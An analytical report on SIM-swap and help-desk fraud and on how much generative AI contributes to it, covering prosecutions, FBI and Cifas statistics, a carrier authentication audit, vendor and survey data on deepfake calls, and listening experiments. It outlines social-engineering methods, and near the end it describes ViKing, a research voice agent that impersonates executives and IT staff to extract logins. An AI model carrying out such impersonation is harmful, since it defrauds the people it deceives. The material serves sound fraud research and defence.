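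The best-described SIM swap on record involved a visit to a shop. In January 2024 a group took over the X account of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the country's financial markets regulator. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Guilty Plea in Hacking of the SEC’s X Account* describes the role of one member, Eric Council. Another member had identified the person whose phone number was linked to the account. Council received that person's date of birth and social security number, and an image of an identity card with the person's name and Council's face.

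Council printed the card on his portable printer, took it to an AT&T store in Huntsville and gave the employee a false reason for needing a new SIM. He put the SIM into a newly bought iPhone, received the password reset codes for the SEC's account and passed them on. Someone then posted in the SEC chairman's name that the agency had approved Bitcoin exchange-traded funds. The price of Bitcoin rose by more than $1,000, then fell by more than $2,000 after the SEC corrected the post. Council drove to Birmingham the same day and returned the phone for cash.

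He admitted to earning about $50,000 from SIM swaps over six months. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, a judge sentenced him to 14 months in prison in May 2025.

A much larger theft seems to have started the same way. Krebs on Security (2024) reports that prosecutors charged three Americans over the theft of more than $400 million in cryptocurrency in November 2022. Before the theft, the group allegedly used a fake ID at an AT&T store to impersonate a customer. The prosecutors didn't name the company that lost the money, but the date and sum match the theft from FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that had declared bankruptcy the same day. The analysis firm Elliptic knew of no other theft of that size at the time.

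Fortune (2024) adds that the alleged impostor, a woman, visited a store in Texas with an ID that showed her own photograph and the name of an FTX employee. The employee was a female executive, which may be why the group sent a woman. A man could use voice conversion to sound like a woman on the phone, but this group apparently recruited a woman instead.

Generative AI could produce an image like the one Council received, but it wouldn't have helped him much. His group already had templates, and FBI agents found more on his laptop. The hard parts were printing a convincing card with his own face on it and presenting it in person to a shop assistant. AI-made documents would matter more at a carrier that lets customers upload a photograph of their ID, because nobody has to print a card or visit a shop.

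### Calls, chats and stolen inboxes

Some SIM swappers do succeed by deceiving carrier employees. Krebs on Security (2025) reports that Noah Urban, a Florida man and central figure in Scattered Spider, was sentenced in August 2025 to ten years in prison and ordered to repay about $13 million. Prosecutors in Florida alleged that he and others had stolen at least $800,000 from five people through SIM swaps. According to PhoneArena's *AT&T and T-Mobile were tricked into granting access to customer info*, Urban deceived employees of both carriers and used staff logins to enter internal systems. PhoneArena attributes his success to his conversation skills, which fits what Carmakal said about the group's callers in the casino attacks.

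In Britain, thieves may be relying less on phone calls to request SIM swaps. Cavaglieri writes in *Mobile networks must step up to prevent Sim-swap fraud*, an article for the consumer organisation Which?, that thieves can request a swap by phone or in a shop but most now do it online. She gives no figures, but two of her three cases show how the online method works.

The first victim, whom Cavaglieri calls Beth, was a customer of the carrier Lebara. In the summer of 2025, thieves posing as her contacted Lebara's online chat several times. Once they got her home address wrong, and another time they said they had lost the phone and forgotten the password. On the third attempt they gave the wrong last four digits for a number Beth often dialled, but Lebara still agreed to remove her email address from the account. The thieves then took over two bank accounts and her PayPal account and spent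 about £3,500, which Beth got back.

Ian, a Vodafone customer, was a victim of port-out fraud. The thieves broke into his email, where they could read the code that reset his Vodafone password and then the authorisation code that British customers use to move a number to another carrier. Meanwhile, someone claiming to be from Vodafone's fraud department called to ask whether he had requested a SIM swap. He said no, but the call probably kept him from contacting the real Vodafone until the transfer had gone through.

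Neither attack required imitating a particular person's voice. Nobody at Lebara heard the thieves, and Ian did not know what Vodafone's fraud staff sound like. A language model could help in a chat window, because it can write polite messages to many agents at once and start again after each refusal. But Beth's attackers needed persistence more than good writing, and a transcript full of wrong answers looks much the same whether a person or a model typed it.

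### How much the absence of AI proves

The lack of AI is most informative in the cases against Council and Carter, because we know how each number was transferred. Council used a printed card and Carter used his position as an employee, so a cloned voice would not have helped at any stage. The accounts of Urban's calls and the Polish break-ins are much less detailed, and either group could have used a language model without a short news report mentioning it.

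Prosecutions also over-represent methods that leave good evidence. Council showed his face to a shop assistant and kept the templates on his computer. A carrier can usually tell which employee's login moved a number, so an insider like Carter is fairly easy to find. Someone abroad who calls through an internet phone service in a synthetic voice leaves much less evidence, and is harder to arrest even if investigators identify him. Few such callers might therefore appear in court even if they were fairly common.

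Court cases also take time. Carter was sentenced almost seven years after his home was searched, and Council 16 months after the SEC swap. Prosecutors took 14 months to bring charges over the 2022 cryptocurrency theft. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Waxahachie Man Sentenced to 70 Months in Federal Prison* describes a comparatively quick case. Kimionte Bennett was indicted in July 2025, pleaded guilty that October, and was sentenced the following year and ordered to repay $1.77 million. Even at that speed, the first SIM swappers to rely on the voice software of late 2026 would probably not appear in court before 2028.

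### The fall in American complaints

Since 2018, the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) has counted the SIM swaps that people report to it. The FBI's *Criminals Increasing SIM Swap Schemes to Steal Millions of Dollars* gives 320 complaints for the three years from 2018 to 2020 and 1,611 for 2021 alone. ASIS International's *Infographic* reproduces the figure for 2022, when complaints peaked at 2,026. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) covers the three years since.

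The table sets these figures beside those of Cifas, a British non-profit organisation whose members share records of fraud.

| Period | FBI complaints | Losses reported to the FBI | Cifas cases (UK) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018–2020 | 320 | about $12 million | – |
| 2021 | 1,611 | over $68 million | – |
| 2022 | 2,026 | over $72 million | – |
| 2023 | 1,075 | $48.8 million | 289 |
| 2024 | 982 | $26.0 million | nearly 3,000 |
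| 2025 | 971 | $17.4 million | 38% more than in 2024 |
| January–June 2026 | – | – | 4,109 |

US losses from SIM swaps have fallen faster than complaints about them, so the average loss per complaint dropped from about $45,000 in 2023 to $18,000 in 2025. SIM swaps now make up roughly one in a thousand complaints to IC3 and an even smaller share of reported losses.

These totals miss some very large thefts. The group charged over the 2022 cryptocurrency theft allegedly took more than $400 million in one night, but the losses in the table add up to about $244 million over eight years. The victim may have gone straight to an FBI field office, or an analyst may have filed the complaint under another heading. IC3 gives each complaint a single crime type, so a SIM swap used to drain a bank account could count as identity theft or a personal data breach. Many victims may never learn that a stolen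 phone number led to their loss.

Some of the decline in SIM-swap complaints probably reflects fewer SIM swaps, since nothing suggests that Americans have become half as willing to complain. Complaints of all kinds to IC3 rose 27%, from 791,790 in 2020 to 1,008,597 in 2025.

Criminals may have found easier ways to get the same one-time codes. A thief who can persuade a customer to read out a code does not need to steal the phone number. The FBI counted about 4,700 complaints in 2025 about account takeovers in which criminals impersonated a bank's support staff by phone or message. Losses were $359.7 million, about twenty times those from SIM swaps. Other criminals have moved on to companies, where a call to the help desk can be worth far more than one customer's savings. Scattered Spider, for example, includes people who began with SIM swaps.

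### The rise in British cases

British figures, by contrast, have risen. Nearly 800 organisations, including banks, retailers and carriers, are members of Cifas and file cases to its National Fraud Database. Cifas' *1,055% surge in unauthorised SIM swaps* (2025) reported nearly 3,000 cases in 2024. Which? gives the 2023 figure as 289. A rise from 289 to 3,000 is 938%, not 1,055%. Cifas may have revised one of the figures, but recorded cases still grew about tenfold in a year.

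Cifas' *Nearly three in five (59%) fraud-risk cases linked to identity fraud* (2026) reports that SIM swaps in the first half of 2026 were up 402% on the same months of 2025. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Fraud Cases Hit Record High in 2026* (2026) puts the number at 4,109. That is 10% of the nearly 40,000 account takeovers and under 2% of all 220,000 cases, although the article says it is 10% of all filings.

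A rise of 402% to 4,109 in the first half of 2026 means that Cifas recorded only about 820 cases in the first half of 2025. But Professional Security reports that cases rose by 38% over 2025 as a whole, which implies a total of roughly 4,000. If both figures are right, members filed some 3,000 cases in the second half of 2025. Most of the increase therefore came between the first and second halves of 2025, and the first half of 2026 was perhaps a third higher than the six months before it.

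A few gangs that found a weakness at one carrier could have caused such a sudden jump, or a large carrier could have begun to file cases that it had previously kept to itself or recorded under another name. Similarly, when Cifas' cases of money mules (people who let criminals use their bank accounts) rose by 69% in the first half of 2026, Infosecurity Magazine attributed part of the rise to better detection and a new filing category. Mike Haley, who runs Cifas, also credits "greater reporting" with giving organisations a clearer view of fraud in general.

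Reports from victims suggest that the early growth was real but smaller than the tenfold rise companies recorded. Which? found that SIM-swap reports to Action Fraud, then the national service for reporting fraud, had doubled in a year. The two periods may not match exactly, but companies probably also became better at recording the crime.

### Why neither series isolates AI

The American and British figures can both be roughly right. The FBI's IC3 gets its reports from victims, while Cifas gets them from companies, and the two countries have different carriers and banks. The figures also cover different periods. IC3's stop at the end of 2025, only months after the British surge seems to have begun, so they would not show a similar US surge in 2026.

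The FBI records whether a complaint mentions AI. In 2025, 14 of the 971 SIM-swap complaints did, with combined losses of $13,082. The share was higher across all crimes, at 22,364 of about a million complaints, with losses of $893 million. These figures count only complaints that mention AI, so they don't show how often SIM swappers use it.

The figure can't support that conclusion, because the carrier's agent hears the call in a SIM swap, while the victim only finds that the phone has stopped working. Someone who wires money after a video call with a fake chief executive can at least describe what happened. The FBI thinks that many victims of investment fraud don't realise how far AI was involved, even though they have usually exchanged messages with the criminals for weeks. The 14 may also include people who only suspected AI, because the FBI applies the AI label to any complaint that refers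 to it.

SIM swappers could plausibly use voice software to sound older. People who were 60 or over or gave no age reported about $10.3 million of the $17.4 million lost to SIM swaps in 2025. If most of that money belonged to older customers, a caller like Urban, who was 20 when he was sentenced, would have had good reason to change his voice.

Cifas publishes no count of AI use in SIM swaps. It blames the rise in 2025 on stolen personal data and "increasingly automated attack methods", according to Professional Security. Those methods could be voice agents, or equally they could be ordinary scripts that try stolen passwords on a carrier's website, which would fit Cavaglieri's remark that most attackers now work online. Cifas also reports growing concern about AI-enabled impersonation and manipulated documents. Yet filings for "false identity" fell by 35% in the first half of 2026, mainly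 in banking and telecoms. The count doesn't show whether fewer criminals tried invented identities or companies caught fewer of them.

### The Princeton audit

Test calls avoid most of these problems because the researchers know how many attempts they made. *An Empirical Study of Wireless Carrier Authentication for SIM Swaps* (Lee, Kaiser, Mayer and Narayanan, 2020) measured how easily a stranger could talk a US carrier into a swap before today's AI existed. The Princeton researchers opened ten prepaid accounts at each of five carriers. Research assistants then called customer service, posed as the account holder and asked to move the number to a new SIM.

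The callers succeeded in 39 of 50 attempted SIM swaps. AT&T, T-Mobile and Verizon agreed every time, Tracfone six times out of ten and US Mobile three times out of ten. The callers didn't know the account PIN. They sometimes got personal questions wrong too, and said they must have been careless when they signed up. Agents usually then tried another check. One correct answer was generally enough, so an account's security depended on the easiest check an agent was willing to use.

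Two of the weakest questions concerned recent calls and recent payments, because anyone can call a customer or add credit to a prepaid account and then know the details of that call or payment. T-Mobile told the researchers in January 2020 that it had stopped using call records to verify customers.

SecurityWeek later described the study as evidence of weak security at major carriers, which is fair for prepaid accounts. The researchers also made a few calls about contract accounts and found tentative signs that some carriers checked those customers more carefully. Carriers usually know more about contract customers, who have passed a credit check, than about people who bought a prepaid SIM in a supermarket.

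In the audit, research assistants with ordinary voices succeeded in all 30 calls to the three largest carriers, so a cloned voice could not have raised the success rate, and AI could only have helped at the time by making more calls. A cloned voice would matter more now if carriers have replaced their weak questions with a check that depends on how the caller sounds, but they are more likely to have chosen one that doesn't, such as a code sent to the customer's app.

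Beth's experience suggests that some carriers still have the old weakness. Lebara's agent asked about a number she often dialled, much like the call-record question that T-Mobile dropped, and let the caller through after a wrong answer. One case at a British carrier can't show how common this is. Repeating the Princeton calls at the same carriers would be the most direct way to find out whether agents have become stricter. A second set of calls with a synthetic voice would show whether AI makes any difference.

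### What new rules can achieve

The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) adopted rules against SIM swaps and port-out fraud in November 2023. As McNamara summarises them, carriers must securely authenticate customers before transferring a number and notify them when someone requests a SIM change. The rules are unlikely to explain most of the fall in complaints, because complaints fell by 47% between 2022 and 2023, before any carrier had to comply, and by only 10% over the next two years. The FCC also postponed its original deadline of July 2024, so the adoption date is a poor starting point for measuring the rules' effect.

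Australia acted earlier. From 2020, its carriers had to make an extra identity check before moving a number to another company, such as sending a code to the existing phone. From 2022, they also had to use stronger checks for other high-risk requests, including SIM swaps. Reported fraud involving number transfers fell after the 2020 change.

The Australian fall is more persuasive than the American one because it is easy to see how the rule would stop a thief. Most people who change carriers still have a working phone and can easily confirm a code, while a thief can't. The same check may not work for SIM swaps, because customers often want a new SIM after losing the old one and so can't receive a code. The carrier must then use another check, perhaps an identity card in a shop, which is the check that Council defeated.

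A before-and-after comparison can show that fraud fell, but seldom why. In Britain, Cifas recorded about 820 cases in the first half of 2025, a drop of more than 40% if its 2024 cases were spread evenly over the year. A regulator that had introduced a rule in January 2025 could have announced a success in July, just before cases roughly quadrupled. Comparing two kinds of fraud when a rule covers only one would give better evidence, and Australia's two steps allow this comparison. If the 2020 rule worked, transfer fraud should have fallen from that year while SIM swaps continued until 2022. If both fell together, arrests or a change in criminals' habits would be a likelier explanation.

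Cavaglieri's cases suggest that notification is the weaker half of the American rules. All three victims received a message about the swap. When Beth asked Lebara about hers, an adviser told her it was a "glitch" and to ignore it. Joanne called Vodafone as soon as she saw the text but still waited ten days to get her number back. Ian's message arrived shortly before his phone went dead. A warning helps only if the carrier can stop or reverse the change quickly, and Ofcom, the British regulator, told Which? that it sets no time limit for returning a stolen number.

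Number locks are meant to prevent SIM swaps. A customer turns on the lock in the carrier's app, and the carrier should then refuse to move the number until the customer turns it off. Verizon introduced one in 2020 and AT&T in 2025, and the FCC's rules require carriers to offer locks for free. A lock could have stopped both Council and Carter if the shop's computer had refused the request rather than just shown a warning that the employee could dismiss.

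Locks, like strong logins, can be bypassed through a weak recovery process. If the carrier's staff will unlock a number for anyone who knows the customer's date of birth, an attacker only has to make one extra request. A thief who has broken into the customer's email, as Ian's did, may be able to reset the carrier password and turn off the lock himself.

Carriers could measure how well locks work by switching them on for a random group of customers and comparing the number of thefts with that in a control group. Simply comparing customers who have locks with those who don't would overstate their effect, because people who seek out a security setting probably also choose better passwords and ignore more suspicious calls. SIM swaps are rare, so the trial would need a very large number of people, but the biggest carriers have tens of millions of customers to choose from.

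## What AI companies' misuse reports, call-centre data and surveys show

Investigators and prosecutors have found almost no AI in attacks on help desks and phone carriers. Companies that analyse calls or poll security chiefs report much more of it. In one 2026 survey, 41% of security chiefs said that a deepfake (AI-made audio or video that imitates a real person) had been used in a call to an employee within the past year. The sources differ mostly because they count different things, but they do disagree on a few points.

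### What Google has seen attackers ask for

A company that runs a language model can see what users type into it, including preparations for an attack that the victim's investigators would never find. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, published in May 2026, draws on what Google can see of how its Gemini models are used and on Mandiant's investigations. It describes attackers who asked models about the hierarchy of departments at large companies, especially finance, internal security and human resources, and about the companies' relationships with outside firms.

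Google Threat Intelligence Group links the hierarchies to phishing messages tailored to people with valuable access, not to phone calls. But this research would also suit someone planning to call a help desk. A hierarchy shows whose account is worth taking over and who that person's manager is. Clorox's agents were supposed to ask for the manager's name. A list of outside firms might reveal which contractor runs the desk.

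In another case, an attacker tried to identify the exact make and model of a target's computer by asking the AI to look for photos of the target using it. Google was concerned that attackers could tailor an exploit to the machine. The information could also help someone impersonating an employee if the help desk asks which laptop they have.

These examples show that attackers use language models to research their targets, but not how often they do so or how much time this saves them. Google Threat Intelligence Group also says that attackers, like other users, most often use models for research and troubleshooting. A request for a company's reporting lines could easily come from a salesperson or a job applicant, so Google usually needs some other reason to suspect the user. This probably skews its examples towards groups it already tracks, many of which it links to governments.

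Some attackers also hide from the provider. They buy anonymous access to models through intermediaries or register accounts automatically, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group. Others can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers without sending anything to a provider. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft face the same limits, since each mainly sees activity on its own services. None of them would normally hear the phone call unless the attacker used that company's speech software to make it.

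A provider can sometimes infer that an attacker used someone else's model. Google's researchers found a program that exploited a previously unknown flaw to bypass MFA on a popular administration tool. They did not think its makers had used Gemini, but they were highly confident that some AI model had helped, partly because the code contained textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score. A phone call leaves no such code to examine. The researchers also suspected voice cloning in pro-Russian videos that impersonated journalists, but those videos were public, so anyone could compare them with the journalists' real voices.

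### The origin of "one in 127"

Pindrop, a US company that sells fraud and deepfake detection for phone calls, has published some of the most detailed figures on contact centres. Its best-known statistic is that one in 127 calls to retailers is fraudulent. Pindrop lists it on a web page under a heading about deepfake fraud, so readers could easily mistake it for the share of callers with synthetic voices.

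The fraud rate in Pindrop's *Voice Intelligence and Security Report* (2025) covers all fraudulent calls to its retail clients in 2024, whether or not the caller's voice was synthetic. It was roughly double the previous year's rate of one in 264 calls. Much of the fraud involved false refund claims, with typical losses of $100 to $250, so the rate doesn't measure account takeover either.

The report contains several other figures that are more relevant to AI, all for 2024.

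| What Pindrop counted | Result |
|---|---|
| Fraudulent calls, as a share of calls to all clients | 0.17%, or 1 in 599 |
| Fraudulent calls, as a share of calls to retailers | 0.79%, or 1 in 127 |
| Calls flagged as synthetic speech | 0.33% of all calls |
| Calls flagged as replayed recordings | 0.61% of all calls |
| Confirmed fraud with a synthetic or replayed voice | 0.90% of confirmed fraud |
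| Confirmed fraud with any voice manipulation, at nine financial institutions | 23%, or 952 of 4,215 calls |

If 0.90% of fraudulent calls used a synthetic or replayed voice, and one call in 599 was fraudulent, then about one call in 67,000 was a fraud of this kind. The share rose to 1.95% in the last quarter, which would mean about one call in 31,000. These estimates are rough because the percentages come from different groups of clients, but both are far below one in 127.

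Pindrop's software flagged 0.94% of all calls as synthetic or replayed voices. That is more than five times the overall fraud rate, so most of the flagged calls can't have been known frauds. Pindrop says that some people with disabilities use synthetic voices, that virtual assistants now call companies for customers, and that a television in the background can sound like a replayed recording. The software may also make mistakes. If it wrongly flagged one genuine call in 300 as synthetic, it would report 0.33% synthetic speech even if nobody had used any.

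Some flagged calls may have been frauds that nobody confirmed. Criminals call banks' automated menus to test stolen data, and a bank may never open a case if no money moves. Pindrop describes one caller who tried more than 400 social security numbers in a bank's menu, over nine calls in three days. Software could do this, but so could a patient person, since the calls took 137 minutes in total.

Pindrop reports that deepfake attacks rose by more than 1,300% in a year, from one every two days to seven a day. Part of the rise may come from better detection, since the number of speech programs used to train Pindrop's detector grew from 120 to 500 in 2024. The company also says that its clients face a fraud attempt every 46 seconds, or about 1,900 a day.

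The report also gives the 0.33% figure for synthetic speech inconsistently, once for the last quarter and once for the whole year. The whole year fits better, because synthetic and replayed voices together reached 2.11% in the last quarter, and replays were about twice as common as synthetic voices. The reported 173% rise in synthetic speech from the first quarter seems to be based on a starting figure that included replays.

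### What fraudulent callers do with their voices

The 23% figure may be a better guide to account recovery than the much lower figure for synthetic and replayed voices. Pindrop's definition of voice manipulation includes voice cloning, typed text read aloud by software, replayed recordings and live changes to pitch or accent. Simple pitch-changing apps don't need generative AI. Still, if nearly a quarter of fraudulent callers at these institutions altered their voices, many of them evidently thought that how they sounded mattered. Pindrop could make the figure much more useful by publishing how many calls involved each technique.

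A caller whose voice doesn't fit the account can still succeed. Pindrop describes a fraudster who called a large US brokerage several times a day to request password resets. Despite "an apparent demographic mismatch", the caller consistently passed the knowledge questions and then started transfers worth tens of thousands of dollars. Across ten financial institutions, fraudulent callers passed knowledge questions 53% of the time on average. The rates ranged from 9% to 90%, and criminals have little reason to use voice software at institutions near the top of that range.

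The clearest case of synthetic speech in the report concerns refunds. A global retailer received tens of thousands of fraudulent refund requests a month, often with nearly identical wording. Some callers took 10 to 20 seconds to answer a question, which suggested they were typing replies for software to read aloud. Pindrop thought the callers were people using the software to hide their identities or overcome a language barrier, rather than autonomous bots. The same method could work on a help desk, although an agent there would have more reason to find the long pauses odd.

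About 39% of the fraudulent calls in Pindrop's data were attempts to take over an account, for example by resetting a login or changing the phone number on file. But Pindrop reports its results by sector, covering banks, credit unions, insurers, brokerages and retailers, so they show little about corporate IT help desks or phone carriers.

### Pindrop's later claims

Pindrop's *The Year Trust Broke* (February 2026) reports that "AI fraud" rose by 1,210% during 2025, while other fraud rose by 195%. The company equates "AI fraud" with "non-live" fraud, a term it had earlier used for both synthetic and replayed voices. It doesn't give the number of AI fraud cases at the start or end of the year.

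If synthetic and replayed voices still made up 1.95% of fraud at the start of 2025, as they did in late 2024, the two growth rates would have raised their share to roughly 8% by December. That would be a large change, but more than nine in ten frauds would still have used an ordinary live voice. The near-tripling of other fraud is surprising, since Pindrop had predicted 8% growth in contact-centre fraud for the year. New clients or a change in what the company counts could have raised both growth rates.

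Pindrop attributes more than half of all fraud at a large US healthcare provider to bots, and counts over 15,000 bot calls there since the summer of 2025. Its researchers found no delays in the replies and none of the sound flaws typical of synthetic speech. They inferred from "programming-style" commands that the callers were bots, and background noise suggested a call-centre operation. People reading from a script in a crowded office could produce much the same evidence.

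Biometric Update, a trade publication, wrote that Pindrop's research found AI-generated elements in more than half of fraud attempts at healthcare contact centres. If this refers to the same finding, the article applied a result from one provider to the whole industry and described suspected bots as AI-generated material.

Pindrop also quotes Matthew Miller of the consultancy KPMG, who says that "we've seen attacks" on IT help desks, among other targets. Miller names no victim and describes no call, and neither does McWalters in the claim about cloned executives. Pindrop then argues on the same page that companies need deepfake detection, and invites readers to book a demonstration. Pindrop has unusually good access to calls, but it chooses which numbers to publish and profits if they alarm people.

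### What Gartner asked security chiefs

Gartner, a research and advisory company, surveyed 297 heads of cybersecurity between March and May 2026. Of these, 41% reported at least one social engineering incident in the previous 12 months that involved a deepfake during an employee's audio call, and 36% reported one during a video call (Gibson, 2026, *Social engineering with deepfakes on the rise*). Older methods were more common, with 79% reporting email phishing or similar fraud and 58% reporting phishing by phone or text message.

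Hinton (2026), in *Four In Ten CISOs Have Met A Deepfake On A Work Call*, points out that the survey counts both detected attempts and successful attacks as "incidents", so the 41% describes exposure rather than loss. But Hinton's article opens by saying that the security chiefs themselves had "sat through" deepfakes, although the question covered calls to any employee. Kobie (2026), in *Nearly half of CISOs have been hit by AI deepfake voice calls*, refers to "attempts" in the text but to security chiefs who were "hit" in the headline.

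The survey doesn't show a rise either. Gartner's *Why CIOs Can’t Ignore the Rising Tide of Deepfake Attacks* (2025) puts the year-earlier figures at 43% for audio calls and 37% for video calls, based on responses from 302 security leaders. With about 300 respondents, chance can easily move such a result by five percentage points either way, so the level could have risen or fallen slightly.

Gartner (2025) also reported from the 2025 survey that 62% of organisations had experienced a deepfake attack, which seems to conflict with these lower figures. The 62% included attacks on automated processes, such as face or voice recognition software, as well as calls to people. At a conference that week, a Gartner analyst said the same share of organisations had experienced "at least one minor incident", which sounds much less dramatic than the press release.

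Few of the incidents may have involved a help desk. Infosecurity Magazine's *Deepfake Attacks Hit Two-Thirds of Businesses* quotes Akif Khan of Gartner, whose example of the most pervasive technique is an attacker impersonating an executive to get an employee to transfer money. Some of the 41% may have been thinking of calls to a help desk, but we don't know how many.

Gartner's own analysts don't treat deepfakes as the main danger. Craig Porter, whom Gibson quotes, expects most attacks to keep relying on "users, stolen credentials, weak recovery processes, and familiar technical methods". Mandiant found something similar in its investigations.

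### A survey that also counts suspicions

Pindrop's own survey produced a higher figure than Gartner's. Palmer (2026), in *Deepfakes Are Becoming a Costly Reality for Businesses, Report Warns*, reports that 74% of more than 250 US security leaders had encountered a suspected deepfake attack in the past year. Pogorelec (2026), in *Deepfakes become a board priority once an executive falls for one*, describes this group as those who "have encountered or suspect" an attack. The survey covered live communication in general, including job interviews, video meetings and help-desk calls.

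Only 10% of respondents said their organisation had defences built for deepfakes, according to Pogorelec. Most of the rest presumably relied on an employee's judgement of a voice or face, or found out afterwards that the real person had not made the call. Finding out afterwards can prove that someone was impersonated, but not that the impostor used AI, since a human mimic on a poor line may also fool an employee. Companies also miss deepfakes that nobody doubts, so their own counts can be too low as well as too high.

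Nearly half of the organisations that had experienced or suspected an attack put the total cost at $500,000 or more, and about a quarter put it at $1 million or more. Pogorelec says these costs include repairs and staff time as well as direct losses. Palmer attributes the losses of over $1 million to "a single incident", which is a stronger claim than a total for the year.

These costs look high beside the FBI's figures. A quarter of 74% is about 18.5% of all respondents. If the same share of just 5,000 US companies had lost $1 million each, the total would be about $925 million, slightly more than the $893 million lost in all 2025 complaints to the FBI that mentioned AI. The FBI's total is incomplete, because many companies don't report such losses, and it may leave out staff time. But the survey may also overstate the costs, either because it attracted people whose companies had been attacked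 or because respondents blamed a deepfake for a break-in that had several causes.

### Where the sources really disagree

The table compares how the main sources count.

| Source | What it counts | Includes failed attempts? | Who decides that AI was involved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026 | Examples of attackers' use of models | Yes, including preparation | The provider's analysts |
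| Pindrop, calls in 2024 | Flagged calls and confirmed fraud | Yes | Detection software |
| Gartner's 2026 survey | Organisations with at least one incident | Yes | The security chief or staff |
| Pindrop's 2026 survey | Organisations that met or suspected an attack | Yes | The security leader or staff |
| Mandiant's figures for 2025 | Intrusions, by how the attacker got in | No | Investigators, if they look for it |

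Gartner's 41% and Pindrop's 0.90% can both be correct because the first is a share of organisations and the second a share of fraudulent calls. If a company received 58 fraudulent calls a year, a little over one a week, and each had a 0.90% chance of using a synthetic or replayed voice, its chance of receiving at least one such call would be 1 − 0.991^58, or about 41%. Almost all its fraudulent callers would still have used their own live voices.

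The 41% in Gartner's survey is also compatible with the findings of Mandiant, which investigates attackers who got in. Most of the deepfake calls in the survey could have failed, or have been attempts to get money rather than a login. Investigators may also have missed some uses of voice software. A few successful AI-aided calls to help desks would fit both sources.

The sources on growth are harder to reconcile. Gartner found no clear change between spring 2025 and spring 2026, while Pindrop reported that AI fraud had multiplied by about 13 during 2025. If deepfake calls had become 13 times as common at every organisation, almost all security chiefs should have reported one by 2026. The increase may have been concentrated in the contact centres of a few retailers and healthcare providers, where the head of security might not hear about each fraudulent refund. If not, much of it probably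 reflects changes in Pindrop's clients, software or definitions.

Estimates of harm also differ. In Gartner's 2025 survey, 6% of cases led to business disruption, financial loss or theft of intellectual property, according to a summary by the news aggregator daily.dev of a report in The Register. In Pindrop's survey a year later, nearly half of the affected organisations reported costs of at least $500,000. The 6% is second-hand and the surveys define costs differently, but staff time alone is unlikely to explain so large a gap. Gartner's lower figure fits better with how rarely AI appears in investigations, and Gartner has less to gain than Pindrop from making deepfakes look expensive, although it also sells advice on dealing with them.

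## Experiments on whether people can recognise or resist an AI caller

The surveys by Gartner and Pindrop depend on employees noticing when a voice is fake, and experiments suggest they often can't. In two large listening tests, people missed between a quarter and two-fifths of synthetic voices and wrongly suspected about a third of real ones. Software that holds phone conversations by itself has also persuaded volunteers to reveal passwords. But nobody seems to have published a controlled test of such software on a working help desk, where the caller has to pass an identity check.

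### Listening tests

Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, used a commercial service to clone the voices of 220 people in the US from two short recordings each. They then played pairs of clips to 304 listeners, who did not know that some voices might be artificial, and asked whether the same person was speaking in both. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, the median listener answered "same" 83% of the time. For real clips of two different people with similar voices, the figure was 11%, so listeners were not just answering "same" to every pair.

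Another 300 listeners heard one clip at a time and judged whether it was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices, compared with 50% expected from guessing.

The clips in these experiments lasted about five seconds on average, and listeners did better with longer and unscripted ones. In a small follow-up with 30 people, median accuracy was 57% for scripted clips and 77% for unscripted ones. Barrington and colleagues therefore suggest asking a suspicious caller open-ended questions, although they couldn't separate the effects of length and content. The advice may not work against voice conversion, in which a human supplies the pauses and hesitations. The clones they tested were produced by software reading transcripts aloud.

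*Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) reports the largest test so far, an online game in which 1,768 players made 35,532 judgments on real speech and the output of 138 speech systems. Players identified 71.2% of the fakes, almost the same as in a similar game in 2021, but their accuracy on real voices had fallen from 72.7% to 64.1%. Müller and Choong conclude that people have become more suspicious of genuine speech. This is plausible, but at least some of the real recordings were new and may have been harder to judge.

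If one caller in 1,000 had a synthetic voice and help desk staff were as accurate as these players, their suspicions would be of little use. In 1,000 calls, they would suspect about 359 genuine callers and have a 71% chance of catching the fake one, so only about one suspicion in 500 would be right.

Listeners may be less suspicious when nobody has mentioned deepfakes. The game's players knew they were looking for fakes and called slightly more than half of the clips artificial, with real and fake clips weighted equally. Barrington's listeners leaned slightly towards calling clips real, and *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* also reports a consistent bias towards labelling clones as human. An agent finding an account and typing notes probably has even less attention to spare for the voice.

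People did worse in two smaller studies, but both have weaknesses. In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, 22 people heard the openings of scam calls, read by humans or by software, and classified only 37.5% of them correctly. The 16 clips used two human and two synthetic voices, so one stiff reader could have lowered the score considerably. The scripts also marked where the human readers should hesitate and say "um", which may have made them sound less human.

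Erscoi and Kinnunen (2026), in *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*, asked 47 people to act as moderators for a social media platform and mark the artificial parts of 20 recordings, which had background sounds added for realism. Participants scored below chance on fully synthetic speech, but the scoring exaggerates their failure because it counted each fifth of a second separately. Someone who flagged one odd moment in an entirely fake recording got a poor score despite having noticed the fake. At a help desk, one odd moment could be enough to prompt an employee to make another check.

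The same experiment tested a warning. Some participants read that a malicious group was targeting the platform's users, while others read that they were evaluating a promising new technology. The warning had no clear effect on accuracy.

Training doesn't seem to help much either. *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* reports that brief training changed listeners' brain responses to AI voices without making them better at telling those voices from real ones. Players of the online game, who learned the right answer after every clip, improved from 67% in their first five rounds to 71% after 15, then levelled off after about 20. Help-desk agents rarely find out which callers were fake, so experience alone may teach them little.

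None of the four tests, two large and two smaller, used a phone line or set out to recruit support staff. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) cites evidence that audio quality affects how well people recognise synthetic speech. Phone lines often remove high frequencies, which could hide flaws in a cloned voice or make a genuine caller sound artificial.

### The first automated callers

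A caller using a cloned voice must still decide what to say. In *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks*, Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues (2024) used a language model for this. Their voice agent, ViKing, ran each call without human help.

The researchers paid 240 people to play a secretary at an invented company and gave them its public and confidential details. Each participant took three calls from the agent, one of them malicious. In that call, the agent posed as another company's chief executive, an IT specialist or someone from human resources, and asked for the chief executive's direct number, the secretary's login or the secretary's social security number.

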